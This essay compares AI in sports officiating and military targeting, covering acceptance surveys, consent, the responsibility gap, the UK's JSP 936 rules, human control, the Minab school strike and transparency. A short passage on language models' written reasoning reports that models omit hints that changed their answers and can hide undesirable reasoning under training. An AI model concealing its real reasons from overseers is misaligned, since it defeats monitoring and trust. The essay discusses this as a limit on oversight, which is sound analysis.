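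The minor-league trials also changed what counted as a correct call. Players said that the automated strike zone was taller than they expected, so the league lowered it. According to the *ABS Dashboard* on Baseball Savant, MLB's statistics site, the top of the zone is now at 53.5% of a player's height and the bottom at 27%. The strike zone is partly a convention, so it was reasonable to let players help set it. Tennis officials could not do the same, since the position of the line doesn't depend on what players expect.

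| Who challenged, 2026 season | Successful challenges |
|---|---|
| Catchers | 59% |
| Batters | 49% |
| Pitchers | 40% |
| All | 54% (5,686 of 10,557) |

The Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) reports that players challenged only 4.35 calls per game and that 54% of the challenged calls were overturned. Players picked the calls they thought were mistakes, so 54% is not the umpires' error rate across all pitches. The figures also don't measure acceptance, because a team that disliked the system would still challenge calls to avoid giving its opponents an advantage.

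Most players who spoke to reporters at the All-Star Game in July liked the system, according to KMJ's *MLB stars praise ABS for more than just accuracy* (2026). The pitcher Dylan Cease found it entertaining, though he admitted that he liked it more when the decision went his way. The same article says that umpires' fears for their reputation had not come true, but its evidence is a catcher's opinion and the fact that only two umpires had lost more than two-thirds of their challenged calls. A survey of the umpires would have been more convincing. One pitcher who had played under the system in the minor leagues told Newsday that umpires can "tighten up" after everyone sees them make a mistake.

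In 2025, most major-league baseball players in one poll opposed robot umpires, but most teams voted for a challenge system, most likely because the poll described a machine that makes the calls and the vote was about one that checks them. In The Athletic's poll of 134 players, reported in Bleacher Report's *MLB Pitcher Says Potential ABS Robot-Umpire Rule Change Would 'Ruin Baseball'*, 63.4% opposed robot umpires calling balls and strikes. When the 30 teams' players voted on the challenge system, 22 clubhouses were in favour, seven were against and one was split.

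The public seems less enthusiastic. In March 2026, Seton Hall Sports Poll's *Strong Support for World Baseball Classic and 2026 MLB Season* (2026) asked 1,536 American adults whether they looked forward to the system. Among baseball fans, 42% did, and 73% said they accepted human error as part of umpiring. The poll reports that support among all Americans fell from 34% to 22% in a year, but the earlier question was whether people would *like to see* the system, which is easier to agree with than looking forward to it. Between October 2025 and March 2026, when the wording stayed the same, support fell by 6 points. Neither question was about whether people would abide by the results.

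Once a team has used up its challenges, any further wrong calls stand, even though the cameras have recorded them. Mike Trout, one of baseball's best-known hitters, called running out of challenges a "game-changer". MLB has in effect accepted more wrong calls than full automation would probably produce, in return for a system its players prefer. Tennis gave up challenges to improve accuracy, and Sabalenka, for one, was glad to see them go, so baseball's approach may not suit every sport.

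### Asking soldiers and the public about military AI

Surveys about military AI rarely concern a system that the respondents have used, and Lushenko's did not. As an article for West Point's Modern War Institute explains, the American military draws its generals and admirals from officers like those he surveyed, so their answers help to predict what the organisation will adopt. They are poorer evidence of whether the sergeants who have to operate a system will accept it. The survey also defined trust as a belief that a new capability will perform as expected, so an officer could trust a weapon in this sense and still think the army should not have it.

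People who accept a system in general may also reject it when the stakes rise. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a study that found strong aversion to algorithmic advice, especially where an attack would cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the advice reduced the aversion. A commander has good reason to be harder to persuade when more civilians could die, so this reluctance is not necessarily a problem to fix.

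*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the broadest recent survey of the public. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The countries were China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the UK and the US.

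| | Non-lethal | Lethal |
|---|---|---|
| AI supports a decision | Analyse satellite images to find enemy supply routes | Identify potential targets for future air strikes |
| A person stays involved | Recommend safe evacuation routes | Suggest options for attack during combat |
| AI acts by itself | Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention |

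In every country, people rated the lethal uses lower on average than the non-lethal ones, and the fully autonomous lethal system lowest. But that system's average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the UK, where it was 3.89.

The wording of the question about the autonomous system probably increased support for it. The question described a "defense system" that destroys "enemy units", and did not mention civilians, errors or who would be responsible for them. When Gallup asked Americans about developing "AI-enabled weapons" in 2025, 48% were opposed and 39% in favour, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Opinion shifted when Gallup asked them to suppose that another country was working on such weapons. A ministry that wanted to report public support, or a campaign group that wanted to report opposition, could get that result by choosing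 the question.

Jungherr and colleagues also found that the best predictor of support was whether people thought AI was good for society in general, for instance by helping the economy to grow. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no association with support when the six uses were taken together, though it predicted lower support for the autonomous lethal system. So these answers mostly reflect people's views on AI and war in general. If the Army halved the error rate of its recognition software, the results of a survey like this probably wouldn't change.

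#### Civilians in a war zone

The survey did not include people in active conflict zones, such as Ukraine, as Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge. This gap is common because interviewers may be unable to reach people safely and those who have fled are hard to sample. The people a system harmed most may be dead, and those living under an occupying army may not dare to answer honestly.

The other measures of acceptance work no better in war. Civilians do not choose whether an army uses a system, and leaving an area after a strike is not a sign of acceptance. They can complain only if they know whom to complain to, and a family whose car was hit will rarely find out whether software had marked it as a target. A ministry that receives no complaints about an AI system has therefore learned almost nothing about whether civilians accept it.

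Researchers could still ask some of these civilians, such as refugees or people in areas where the fighting has ended, about specific uses instead of "military AI". They should expect the answers to depend on which army uses the system. Someone may welcome AI that helps to shoot down drones over their city but reject the same software if the army that sent the drones uses it. Until somebody does this research, a defence ministry should say that it does not know whether these civilians accept its systems, and should not substitute a poll of its own voters.

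### Consent when an athlete cannot refuse

Professionals on the ATP Tour have to play under electronic line calling. Its cameras track the players as well as the ball, and the ATP expects to use the data for performance analysis, new statistics and future commercial opportunities. Players must agree to all of this to work at the top of the sport, so their agreement can hardly be called free consent.

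For the officiating itself, a collective decision makes more sense than individual consent, because two opponents need the same line-calling system and one player's refusal would bind the other. Baseball is a useful example because its players voted. The vote is good evidence of what players wanted, but seven clubhouses had to accept a system they had voted against. The players also had no veto. The committee that adopted the system has six team owners, four players and one umpire, so the owners could have passed it by themselves.

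A tournament can judge whether a ball was in without selling the data or using it to assess a player's fitness, so a player could refuse these uses without affecting anyone else's match. A tour that takes consent seriously should ask about them separately and let players say no without losing their place.

The pressure can be worse at lower levels. The Australian Sports Commission calls for informed consent to the use of sensitive data, especially from children and young people. But suppose a coach asks a 16-year-old to wear a sensor that estimates her emotional state, and the same coach picks the team. She may understand the consent form and still feel unable to refuse. A club could reduce the pressure by having someone else collect the forms and not tell the coach who declined. If the club can't offer a real choice, it should either justify collecting the data on grounds other than consent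 or not collect it. Soldiers are in a similar position when an officer tells them to wear a chest strap like the one in ATRACT.

### Whether acceptance should be a principle

None of the six main lists of principles for defence and sport includes acceptance, and there is a good argument for leaving it out. People often accept bad systems, and they also reject good ones. Many participants in Holbrook's drone experiment followed a robot's random advice. Khachanov would rather have line umpires, yet before players could challenge calls, elite officials got about 14% of close balls wrong. If acceptance were a requirement, an organisation could meet it with a good advertising campaign, and a reliable system could fail it because it performed badly once on television.

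The opposing argument is that some decisions work only if people accept them. One example is the evacuation routes in Jungherr's survey. An AI system might find the safest road out of a town, but if residents think the army recommending it is lying, they will take another road or stay at home, and the safer route won't protect them. According to the Modern War Institute, operators' lack of trust can similarly slow the approval of targets and leave a new capability less useful than planned. A line call depends less on acceptance, because players carry on even when they are furious, but it is meant to settle the point, and it does that badly if a player leaves the court believing that someone stole a game.

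How much weight to give the acceptance of the people affected depends on what the decision is for. No army will ask enemy soldiers to approve an attack on them, and their refusal would not make a lawful attack unlawful. Civilians near the target have a much stronger claim, mainly to protection, and they would not lose it because a survey found that civilians accepted the system.

A requirement for acceptance is more useful if it obliges an organisation to find out what the people affected think and respond to it than if it sets a minimum level of approval. For a tennis tournament, the requirement might be: "The organiser must survey all players anonymously before and after the event, asking them to choose between the current system and at least one alternative. It must explain every malfunction to the players involved within 24 hours. If more than a third of players prefer an alternative,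 it must either change the system or publish its reasons for keeping it." The figures are invented, but it would be clear if a tournament failed any part of this requirement, and better publicity alone would not be enough to meet it.

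## Assigning responsibility to named people

An organisation can explain a malfunction to the people harmed only if somebody has the job of finding out what happened. Contributors to an AI system's mistake may include the people who labelled the training data, built the model, connected it to other equipment, approved its use and acted on its output. Some philosophers think that if a weapon were autonomous enough, none of these people would deserve the blame.

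### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

Suppose the Army's recognition software marks a tractor as a rocket launcher, an operator passes on the location, and the artillery kills the farmer. "Who was responsible?" could then mean four different things:

- Causal responsibility covers everyone and everything that contributed to the death, including the person who mislabelled tractors in the training images, the software, the operator and the gunner.
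- Moral responsibility belongs to those who deserve blame. The gunner may deserve none if the order seemed lawful and gave no reason for doubt.
- Legal responsibility depends on the law that applies. A court might find that no individual committed a crime, while the state still has to pay compensation.
- Accountability is the duty to answer to somebody for what happened. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, set out three stages: a person gives an account, those entitled to it ask questions, and they then reach a judgement and may impose a sanction.

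Oimann (2023) points out in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapon systems) that accountability and moral responsibility do not always fall on the same person. A commander who took over the artillery unit that morning may have to explain the farmer's death to an inquiry, even if a predecessor made all the mistakes.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

According to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), the operator is usually held responsible for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer for one that doesn't. Both rules depend on somebody being able to control and predict the machine. Matthias argues that this condition doesn't hold for machines that keep learning. For example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer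 could not have foreseen the delay because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. If the system learns by trial and error, some mistakes are unavoidable.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied this to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. It has made no targeting error and has disobeyed no order. The combined argument runs as follows:

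1. It is permissible to use a weapon only if somebody can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. A person can justly bear responsibility for an outcome only if they could control and foresee it.
3. The designers of an autonomous weapon can't control or foresee what it will choose to attack.
4. The commander who sends it out can't either.
5. The weapon can't bear responsibility itself, because nobody can punish it.
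6. So if it kills unjustly, nobody can justly bear responsibility, and it is wrong to use it.

Sparrow defends the first premise as a minimum of respect for the enemy. He holds that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible for the killing and why it was done. On the fifth premise, he argues that punishment requires a capacity to suffer, which no existing machine comes close to having. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but not mature enough to take the blame.

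He thinks requiring human approval for each attack would only postpone the problem, because faster combat and jammed communications will push armies to drop the requirement. He adds that a version of the problem arises even if a person makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may have to rely on an AI system to tell friend from foe, and it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame if the system is wrong.

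### Which premise each reply attacks

Some critics reject the first premise. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Oimann summarises, compare autonomous weapons to a bridge. If a bridge collapses in a storm too rare for its safety standard to cover, there may be nobody to blame for the deaths. They are a tragic accident, and we build bridges despite that risk. This shifts the question of responsibility to whoever set the standard. However, people who use a bridge benefit from it, whereas civilians near a target get nothing in return for the risk.

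Others dispute the second premise by suggesting that a person can volunteer for responsibility. A commander might sign a "blank cheque" in advance, accepting blame for whatever the weapon does. The relatives would then have a named person to hold responsible, but the commander's acceptance would hardly be voluntary if their career depended on signing.

Several replies target the third and fourth premises. Joanna Bryson and others regard autonomous weapons as tools, and hold the people who made and used them responsible for the weapons' decisions. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) focuses on the commander, who chose to activate the weapon and could foresee that an autonomous system might make errors.

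The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the fifth premise by considering whether the machine could be punished. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, also rejects the responsibility gap. According to Oimann, he holds that an autonomous weapon is either a social institution, made up of human decisions, or a genuine agent. That view leaves no intermediate category for Sparrow's child soldiers.

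The reply about the commander seems the most convincing for current weapons. Sparrow himself accepts that a commander who uses a merely unpredictable weapon is like one who fires long-range artillery, knowing that some shells will miss. The Army's recognition software would not learn during an operation, so its developers could test the exact version the operators use. But a commander can only accept a risk that somebody has described honestly. If a supplier hid the software's failures in bad weather, it should take much of the blame.

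The dispute is unresolved for machines that form their own goals. Better records would not settle it, because investigators could learn from a log what caused a death without learning who deserves blame. Oimann also warns against closing the responsibility gap too easily by holding the developers responsible. Manufacturers have a duty to make a safe weapon, but users are still responsible for how they use it.

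Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look harder to close than it is. Legislators can make a manufacturer or a state pay for harm it could not have foreseen, and some of the proposals Oimann reviews would do this. Victims would then receive compensation even without agreement on who is morally to blame.

Blame is only part of the problem. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people working with swarms of robots, uses a distinction between four gaps. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision, no explanation from public bodies to citizens, or nobody able and motivated to prevent the harm. An organisation can do a lot about the last three by naming people in advance.

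### Naming people under JSP 936

The Ministry of Defence says that people remain responsible for the use of AI, and that this responsibility does not fall only on the operator. JSP 936 turns this into a procedure:

1. Those who govern a project identify a responsible person for each factor that contributes to the outcome, such as the correctness of the training data. They also define and agree each person's responsibilities.
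2. Each of the ministry's top-level organisations appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who sets up the necessary roles and ensures that there is adequate assurance. Every AI project must identify its RAISO.
3. The team states, for each agreed context of use, where people exercise control and who is ultimately accountable.
4. When a system moves to another organisation, the current RAISO makes sure that the recipient has proper accountability arrangements. The new RAISO must understand and accept the risk.
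5. If the context of use changes, the team re-examines how people exercise control and whether the lines of responsibility are still clear.

The ministry does not prescribe a full set of roles, because projects differ too much. For the Army's software, a team might fill them in like this:

| Contribution | Named person | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The supplier's head of data | Where the images came from and whether the labels are right |
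| Model | The supplier's chief engineer | Honest test results and a list of known weaknesses |
| Integration | The Army's integration lead | Whether the operator's screen correctly shows what the model found |
| Approval | The project's senior owner | The stated use and the risk that remains |
| Operation | The artillery commander | The area, the hours and the number of operators on duty |
| Individual checks | The operator on shift | Following the checking procedure in the time allowed |
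| Shutdown | The duty officer | Stopping the software when it leaves its tested conditions |

The last row fills a gap in JSP 936, which requires a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds to be taken out of use but does not say who gives the order. An operator who sees the software marking ambulances at two in the morning needs to know whom to call or, preferably, have the authority to stop it.

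The approval level for a project depends on its risk, but the handover rule requires a check only if there is a second RAISO. If one Army unit develops the software and passes it to another, both may have the same RAISO, so nobody new examines the risk. It would be better to require the commander of the receiving unit to accept the risk as well. Military officers also change jobs often, so the record should give the post, the person and the dates, and each successor should sign it.

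Suppose the Army then moves the software from sorting recorded video to marking live targets, which leaves much less time for each check. Under the fifth step, the old signatures are not enough. The head of data may have agreed to answer for labels that were good enough if an analyst double-checked them, and would reasonably want to test them again before anyone used them to aim artillery.

Naming someone as responsible can make them accountable for a failure without making them deserve the blame. If a commander puts one tired operator in charge of six screens and the operator's name is on the form, the operator becomes what *Crisis Governance at the Joints* calls a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and the person nearest to the machine similarly absorbs the blame for failures elsewhere. Nobody should therefore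 have to sign for something they lack the information, time or authority to change.

### The people between developers and users

The integration lead is the easiest person to leave out of such a table. Integrators fit an AI system into existing equipment and procedures, and explain developers' and users' needs to each other. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) argues that when something goes wrong, people tend to blame a design fault or user error and forget the integrators. The article is about AI that advises governments on whether to go to war, but integrators could be overlooked in targeting too.

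Suppose the Army's model outputs "possible launcher, 62% confidence, image taken 40 minutes ago". The shared map has no fields for confidence or time, so the integrators convert this into a red triangle. The developers provided an accurate report, and the operator correctly read the triangle as a launcher. The mistake happened between them, in the conversion, and testing the model or the operator might not reveal it. The operator error at Wimbledon in 2025 also occurred between the tracking software and the umpire.

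Müller and colleagues give a wartime example of a good technology that people used badly. In 1942 the Japanese navy repeatedly used the same codeword, "AF", for a location that American codebreakers suspected was Midway. The Americans broadcast a false message about a water shortage there, and the Japanese then reported that AF was running low on water. Better training in how to use the codes might have prevented this. It is debatable whether that training was an integrator's job, but somebody needed to be responsible for it.

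Integrators may also find it hard to object, because they can be outside contractors while the users are senior officers or politicians who can overrule or dismiss them. Müller and colleagues recommend specific training, minimum standards for the role and organised discussions with users. JSP 936 requires teams integrating a system to analyse differences between the test environment and the final system, but it does not name an integrator among the responsible roles. A team can add one under the general duty to identify people for every contributing factor. The integrator should also be able to refuse to release the system, and to report that refusal to someone other than the user who wants the system.

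### Meaningful human control

If people are to answer for a system's effects, they need some control over them. The term "meaningful human control" became popular through Article 36, a campaign group, but governments have not agreed on a definition. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, describe six dimensions that a NATO research team developed. They cover whether a person:

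- can choose freely among the possible courses of action;
- can change the system's behaviour;
- has enough time to decide and act;
- understands the situation;
- understands the system and the quality of its information;
- can predict what the system will do and how the environment will affect it.

Each dimension is a matter of degree. In one mode, the Army's software sends a location to the artillery unless the operator objects within ten seconds. The operator can change the outcome by pressing a button, so the system does well on the second dimension. But if five locations appear at once, the operator has two seconds for each and may not understand the situation or why the locations were marked. Boardman and McNeish use the term "nominal human control" for cases like this, in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy.

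People cannot always supervise a system continuously. One that shoots down incoming missiles, for example, may have to react faster than any person can. People then have to control it in advance by limiting where, when and at what it can fire. This control can be meaningful if the commander understands the limits and conditions stay within them, but it gives the people who set and test the limits much more responsibility.

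#### The British and American wording

The Ministry of Defence bases its policy on "meaningful human control", exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". The US Department of Defense instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, the department's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, and remained when the department revised the directive in January 2023. JSP 936, from November 2024, commits the ministry to a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026.

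The British wording is about controlling a system and its effects, while the American wording is about judging whether and how to use force. Suppose a commander releases a drone to search an area for an hour and attack any armoured vehicle it finds. The commander has decided when, where and why to use force, which could satisfy the American wording even if nobody can recall the drone. A British team would also have to explain how people control the drone's effects during that hour. It might cite the limits on area and time, but whether those were enough would depend on how likely the drone was to mistake a civilian vehicle for a target there.

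The two phrases may differ less in practice than they seem to. Both leave the amount of human involvement to be decided case by case, and neither requires a person to approve each shot. A requirement needs more detail, such as "The commander must be able to cancel an attack until 20 seconds before impact, and must have seen an image of the area less than 10 minutes old."

International rules might eventually supply some of this detail. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), governments agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.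 Until there is a text, national policies such as these two will matter more.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (95.5 WSB, 2026) calls this the deadliest reported strike of the war. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) says more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, and notes that some reports put the total as high as 175.

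The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that US lawmakers demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon still had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

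Information about the causes therefore comes from leaks. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the internal review, who said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike. Erfan, whose newsletter campaigns against the Trump administration, repeats this under a headline saying that the Pentagon "blames AI", which goes further than the reported findings. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) adds that US officials knew within hours that their own military was responsible. President Trump had publicly blamed Iran. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, so its account is not independent of the dispute.

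The role of AI is less certain still. Newsweek reports that Palantir's targeting system, Maven, helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model, Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026). A supplier can hardly account for what its model did if it can't find out what that was.

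#### How long each target got

If one person had checked 1,000 targets one after another, without a break, the average time for each would have been

24 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 = 86.4 seconds

This figure is a poor guide to how long each check took, because many people could have worked at the same time. Ten people checking different targets around the clock would have had an average of over 14 minutes for each, and 50 people would have had 72 minutes. If two people had to check every target, those times would be halved. Staff may also have reviewed some targets long before the war, or considered and rejected others that do not appear in the total. Nobody outside the military can calculate the true figure without knowing the number of staff, their tasks and when they did the work.

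If one officer had to approve all 1,000 targets that day, that officer had at most 86 seconds for each on average, however many teams of analysts had worked on them in parallel. Even a day-long study of a building can be worthless if it was done years earlier, because the building's use could have changed since then. An investigator would need the date of the latest image and the time of each check, as well as the average time per target.

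#### Applying the British procedure

JSP 936 does not bind the US military, but it gives an investigator a reasonable set of questions.

| What JSP 936 asks for | Question about Minab | What officials reportedly found |
|---|---|---|
| A named person for the correctness of data | Who had to confirm that the intelligence was current? | The intelligence was flawed and the images were outdated |
| A fresh check when the context of use changes | Who reconsidered the reliance on AI when staff numbers fell? | Staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI both contributed |
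| Extra expert checks on AI output behind risky decisions | Who checked this target, with what evidence and for how long? | AI did work that had taken analysts hours |

Without the Pentagon's findings, the public has no official answer to any of these questions. The third request is weaker than it looks, because JSP 936 says only that experts "should" make the extra checks, when it ought to say "must" for decisions about whom to attack.

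If the leaks are accurate, the strike is a poor example of the gap that Matthias and Sparrow describe, because people could have updated the images, kept more staff or relied less on the software. The difficulty is more likely what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to decide how much each should answer for. The last person to approve the target may take the blame for decisions about staffing and data that others made months before. A list of named people, written before the war, would have given someone a reason to ask whether the images were still current and given investigators somewhere to start, though it would not have prevented the strike by itself.

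### Why a tennis umpire's job is clearer

When a line-calling system fails, the chair umpire has the authority to make the call or, if that isn't possible, to have the point replayed. The umpire may get it wrong, but everyone knows who is responsible for the decision.

A replay also repairs much of the harm without anyone having to establish who caused it. The player gets another chance within a minute, and the organisers can look for the fault afterwards. But a player who should have won the original point may lose the replay, and a replay does not help if nobody finds the fault until after the match.

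Cranefield and Oren describe four remedies that a public body can offer after a failure: correcting the error, punishing those responsible, paying compensation and preventing a recurrence. A wrong line call can often be corrected, but an error in war usually cannot. For the families in Minab, only the other three remedies remain, and each depends on finding out who did what. A military team therefore has to settle questions of responsibility before it uses a system, whereas a tournament can settle some of them afterwards.

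Armies could still copy the umpire's authority to stop play. Pausing a match delays it by a few minutes, but holding fire may let an enemy escape or put friendly troops in danger, so a commander can't allow it for every small doubt. The rule for the Army's software might let any operator hold an attack for two minutes without giving a reason. Only the artillery commander could then overrule the operator, and the decision would be recorded under the commander's name.

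## Deciding what to disclose and explain, and to whom

An operator who holds an attack for two minutes needs to know how sure the software is and how old its image is. A family whose tractor the artillery has hit needs to know whether software played a part and whom to ask about it. An enemy would like to know all of this. A principle that says only "be transparent" does not settle who should get what, partly because the word covers four different things:

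- saying that AI is used
- publishing test results
- keeping records that allow someone to trace a decision
- explaining one decision.

An organisation can disclose that it used AI without explaining how. The foreword to JSP 936 carries a note that an "AI/Human partnership" helped to produce it and the cover page, and that humans alone wrote and reviewed the rest of the document. Readers learn that AI was used, but not which program, what it wrote or how anyone checked it. That is enough detail for a foreword, but not for a list of targets. The Ministry of Defence requires a label on any document or image that AI helped to make. If acting on the output carries a high risk, the person who owns that risk should also be able to see how developers built and tested the AI.

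The table lists what five kinds of people may need to know, with the Army's recognition software as the example for the first three and an injury-prediction model as the example for the athlete.

| | That AI is used | Test results | Records | Explanation of one decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Which marks on the screen come from software | Error rates in today's conditions | Seldom needed during a shift | Confidence, age of the image, a second source to check |
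| Commander | Every step that depends on AI | Error rates, untested conditions, remaining risk | Recent faults | For disputed or high-risk targets |
| Investigator | Every AI component and its version | All results, including failures | The complete log | Whatever the log allows someone to reconstruct |
| Athlete | Before the team uses her data | How often a warning is right for athletes like her | Her own data, so that she can correct it | The main reasons, and how to challenge them |
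| Member of the public | Which kinds of decision involve AI | A summary | Confirmation that someone independent can see them | Usually only if the decision affects them |

Giving people more information about a system does not always help them. At Wimbledon in 2025, the umpire needed to know only that the tracking was off, but nobody told them, as the club's chief executive acknowledged in The Next Web (2025). A warning light would have helped more than a report on the system's accuracy. The Ministry of Defence sensibly tells teams to work out what each group does with a system before deciding how much that group has to understand.

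### Whether testing can replace an explanation

The British principle of "understanding" combines transparency with explainability. But the Ministry of Defence concedes that it can be impossible to explain in human terms how a machine-learning system reached a particular decision. Engineers may know exactly how they trained a network but be unable to work out from its millions of numerical weights why it marked a particular vehicle. The ministry therefore relies on testing: "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." Tests can show how risky a system is overall, so that people can judge whether its benefits justify the risk.

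People accept limited explanations in other areas. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and a line judge can't say much more than "I saw it land out".

The objection is that someone who knows only that a system is reliable overall can't tell why it made a particular decision or how to contest it. Suppose the Army's software wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles as military, and yours is one of them. You can't learn from the error rate what made your vehicle look military, so you don't know what evidence would show that the software was wrong. If the only answer to a complaint is that the system is usually right, no complaint can succeed.

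Defenders of testing can reply that people can contest a decision without knowing how the network works internally. A person can challenge the input ("that image is 40 minutes old"), the conditions ("you never tested it in snow") or the result ("a second drone shows a plough"). Tennis players who challenged a line judge's call got a second measurement, without an explanation of how the judge had made the call. A plausible but false explanation could also do more harm than no explanation, because it might persuade someone to drop a justified complaint.

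This reply is right about the network's inner workings, but it depends on the person knowing the input and the conditions and having access to a second check. An organisation that relies on testing still has to provide that information and that check. JSP 936 covers part of this. It requires clearly signposted ways to seek redress if AI might affect people's well-being. It only recommends that teams identify other sources of information when AI advises an operator, and that models come with explanations of their output and measures of uncertainty that each group can understand. It would be reasonable to make the measures of uncertainty compulsory for anything connected to a weapon.

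Another problem is that the ministry puts the most weight on testing in a field where testing is often weakest. Suppose every rocket launcher on the Army's test range had left deep tracks in the mud, and the model learned to recognise the tracks. It would pass every test there but fail on a road, where launchers leave no tracks. An engineer might notice the mistake by highlighting the parts of each image that most affected the result. Such methods may not justify a decision to the person it harms, but they can show that a good test result is misleading.

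#### A language model's written reasoning

Language models seem to avoid the problem because they can write out their reasoning before they answer. An officer who asks a model to compare two routes may get a page of sensible reasons for taking the northern one.

Recent research gives little support for treating that page as a full explanation. In a common type of experiment, researchers add a hint to a question and the model changes its answer to match, but its written reasoning often leaves out the hint and gives other grounds for the answer. Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing down any steps, and training that penalises undesirable reasoning can remove it from the text without changing the model's behaviour.

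The text is still worth keeping. If it contains a bad reason, such as a plan to get round a safety check, somebody should investigate. But a good reason is only weak evidence that the answer depended on it. If the stated reason for recommending the northern route is that a bridge in the south is down, the officer can test this by changing the input so that the bridge is intact and asking again several times. If the recommendation never changes, the bridge was probably not the deciding factor.

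### The line-calling replay

The replay of a close call is probably the most widely seen explanation of a machine's decision in sport. Hawk-Eye's *Electronic Line Calling Technology* describes how the company makes it. Up to ten cameras film the court, and software finds the centre of the ball in each image. The software combines the camera views to locate the ball in three dimensions, repeats this for each frame and joins the positions into a path. It then uses the path to calculate where the ball touched the court, and draws an animation. The mark on the screen shows this calculated position, although it looks like a picture of what happened.

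In the 2007 Wimbledon final, Rafael Nadal challenged an "out" call against Roger Federer. The replay showed the ball in by 1 mm, and the umpire accepted the result. Federer asked the umpire to turn the machine off. In their 2008 paper *You cannot be serious!*, Cardiff University sociologists Collins and Evans used this call to argue that such replays mislead the public about measurement.

Collins and Evans start from the average error that Hawk-Eye reported, 3.6 mm, which is larger than the margin of the call. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 1 in 20 is larger than 9 mm. Viewers see a crisp mark touching a crisp line, with no indication of this error. Collins and Evans add that "in by 1 mm" has no clear meaning on a real court, because the ball is furry and nobody can paint the edge of a line on grass that precisely. They proposed showing a margin of error around the mark and putting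 a "health warning" on each replay that it is a simulation. The Bank of England already did something similar by drawing its inflation forecasts as a widening fan.

The table extends their calculation, assuming that errors follow a bell curve and that balls near the line are equally likely to land at any distance from it. The last column uses the lower average error of 2.6 mm that Hawk-Eye gives in its own description.

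| Replay shows the ball in by | Chance it was out, average error 3.6 mm | Chance it was out, average error 2.6 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 41% | 38% |
| 5 mm | 13% | 6% |
| 10 mm | 1% | 0.1% |

On either figure, the call against Federer was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A replay showing the ball in by 10 mm would look about as definite but deserve far more confidence.

#### What the inventor and the federation replied

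Paul Hawkins, who invented Hawk-Eye, said that no system has zero error but "at some point you have to make a decision". In This is Hampshire's *Keeping the hawkeye on the ball*, he also said that the human eye can be wrong by a couple of centimetres and that his system had never made an incorrect call in thousands of ITF tests. Popular Science's *How Accurate Is Hawk-Eye, Tennis’s Ball-Caller?* quotes Stuart Miller, then head of the ITF's technical centre, as saying "I'm not sure that the role of Hawk-Eye is public education".

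Hawkins is right that a match needs a decision, and a margin of error on the screen would not change who wins the point. Umpires have never announced their error rates either. But Collins was criticising what the public sees, not asking tennis to give up the system, which he called "a great machine" in Sports Video Group's *Professors Say Public Needs to Know Sports Dispute Technology Not Perfect* (2008). People know that an umpire's call is a judgement and could be wrong, but an animation looks like evidence.

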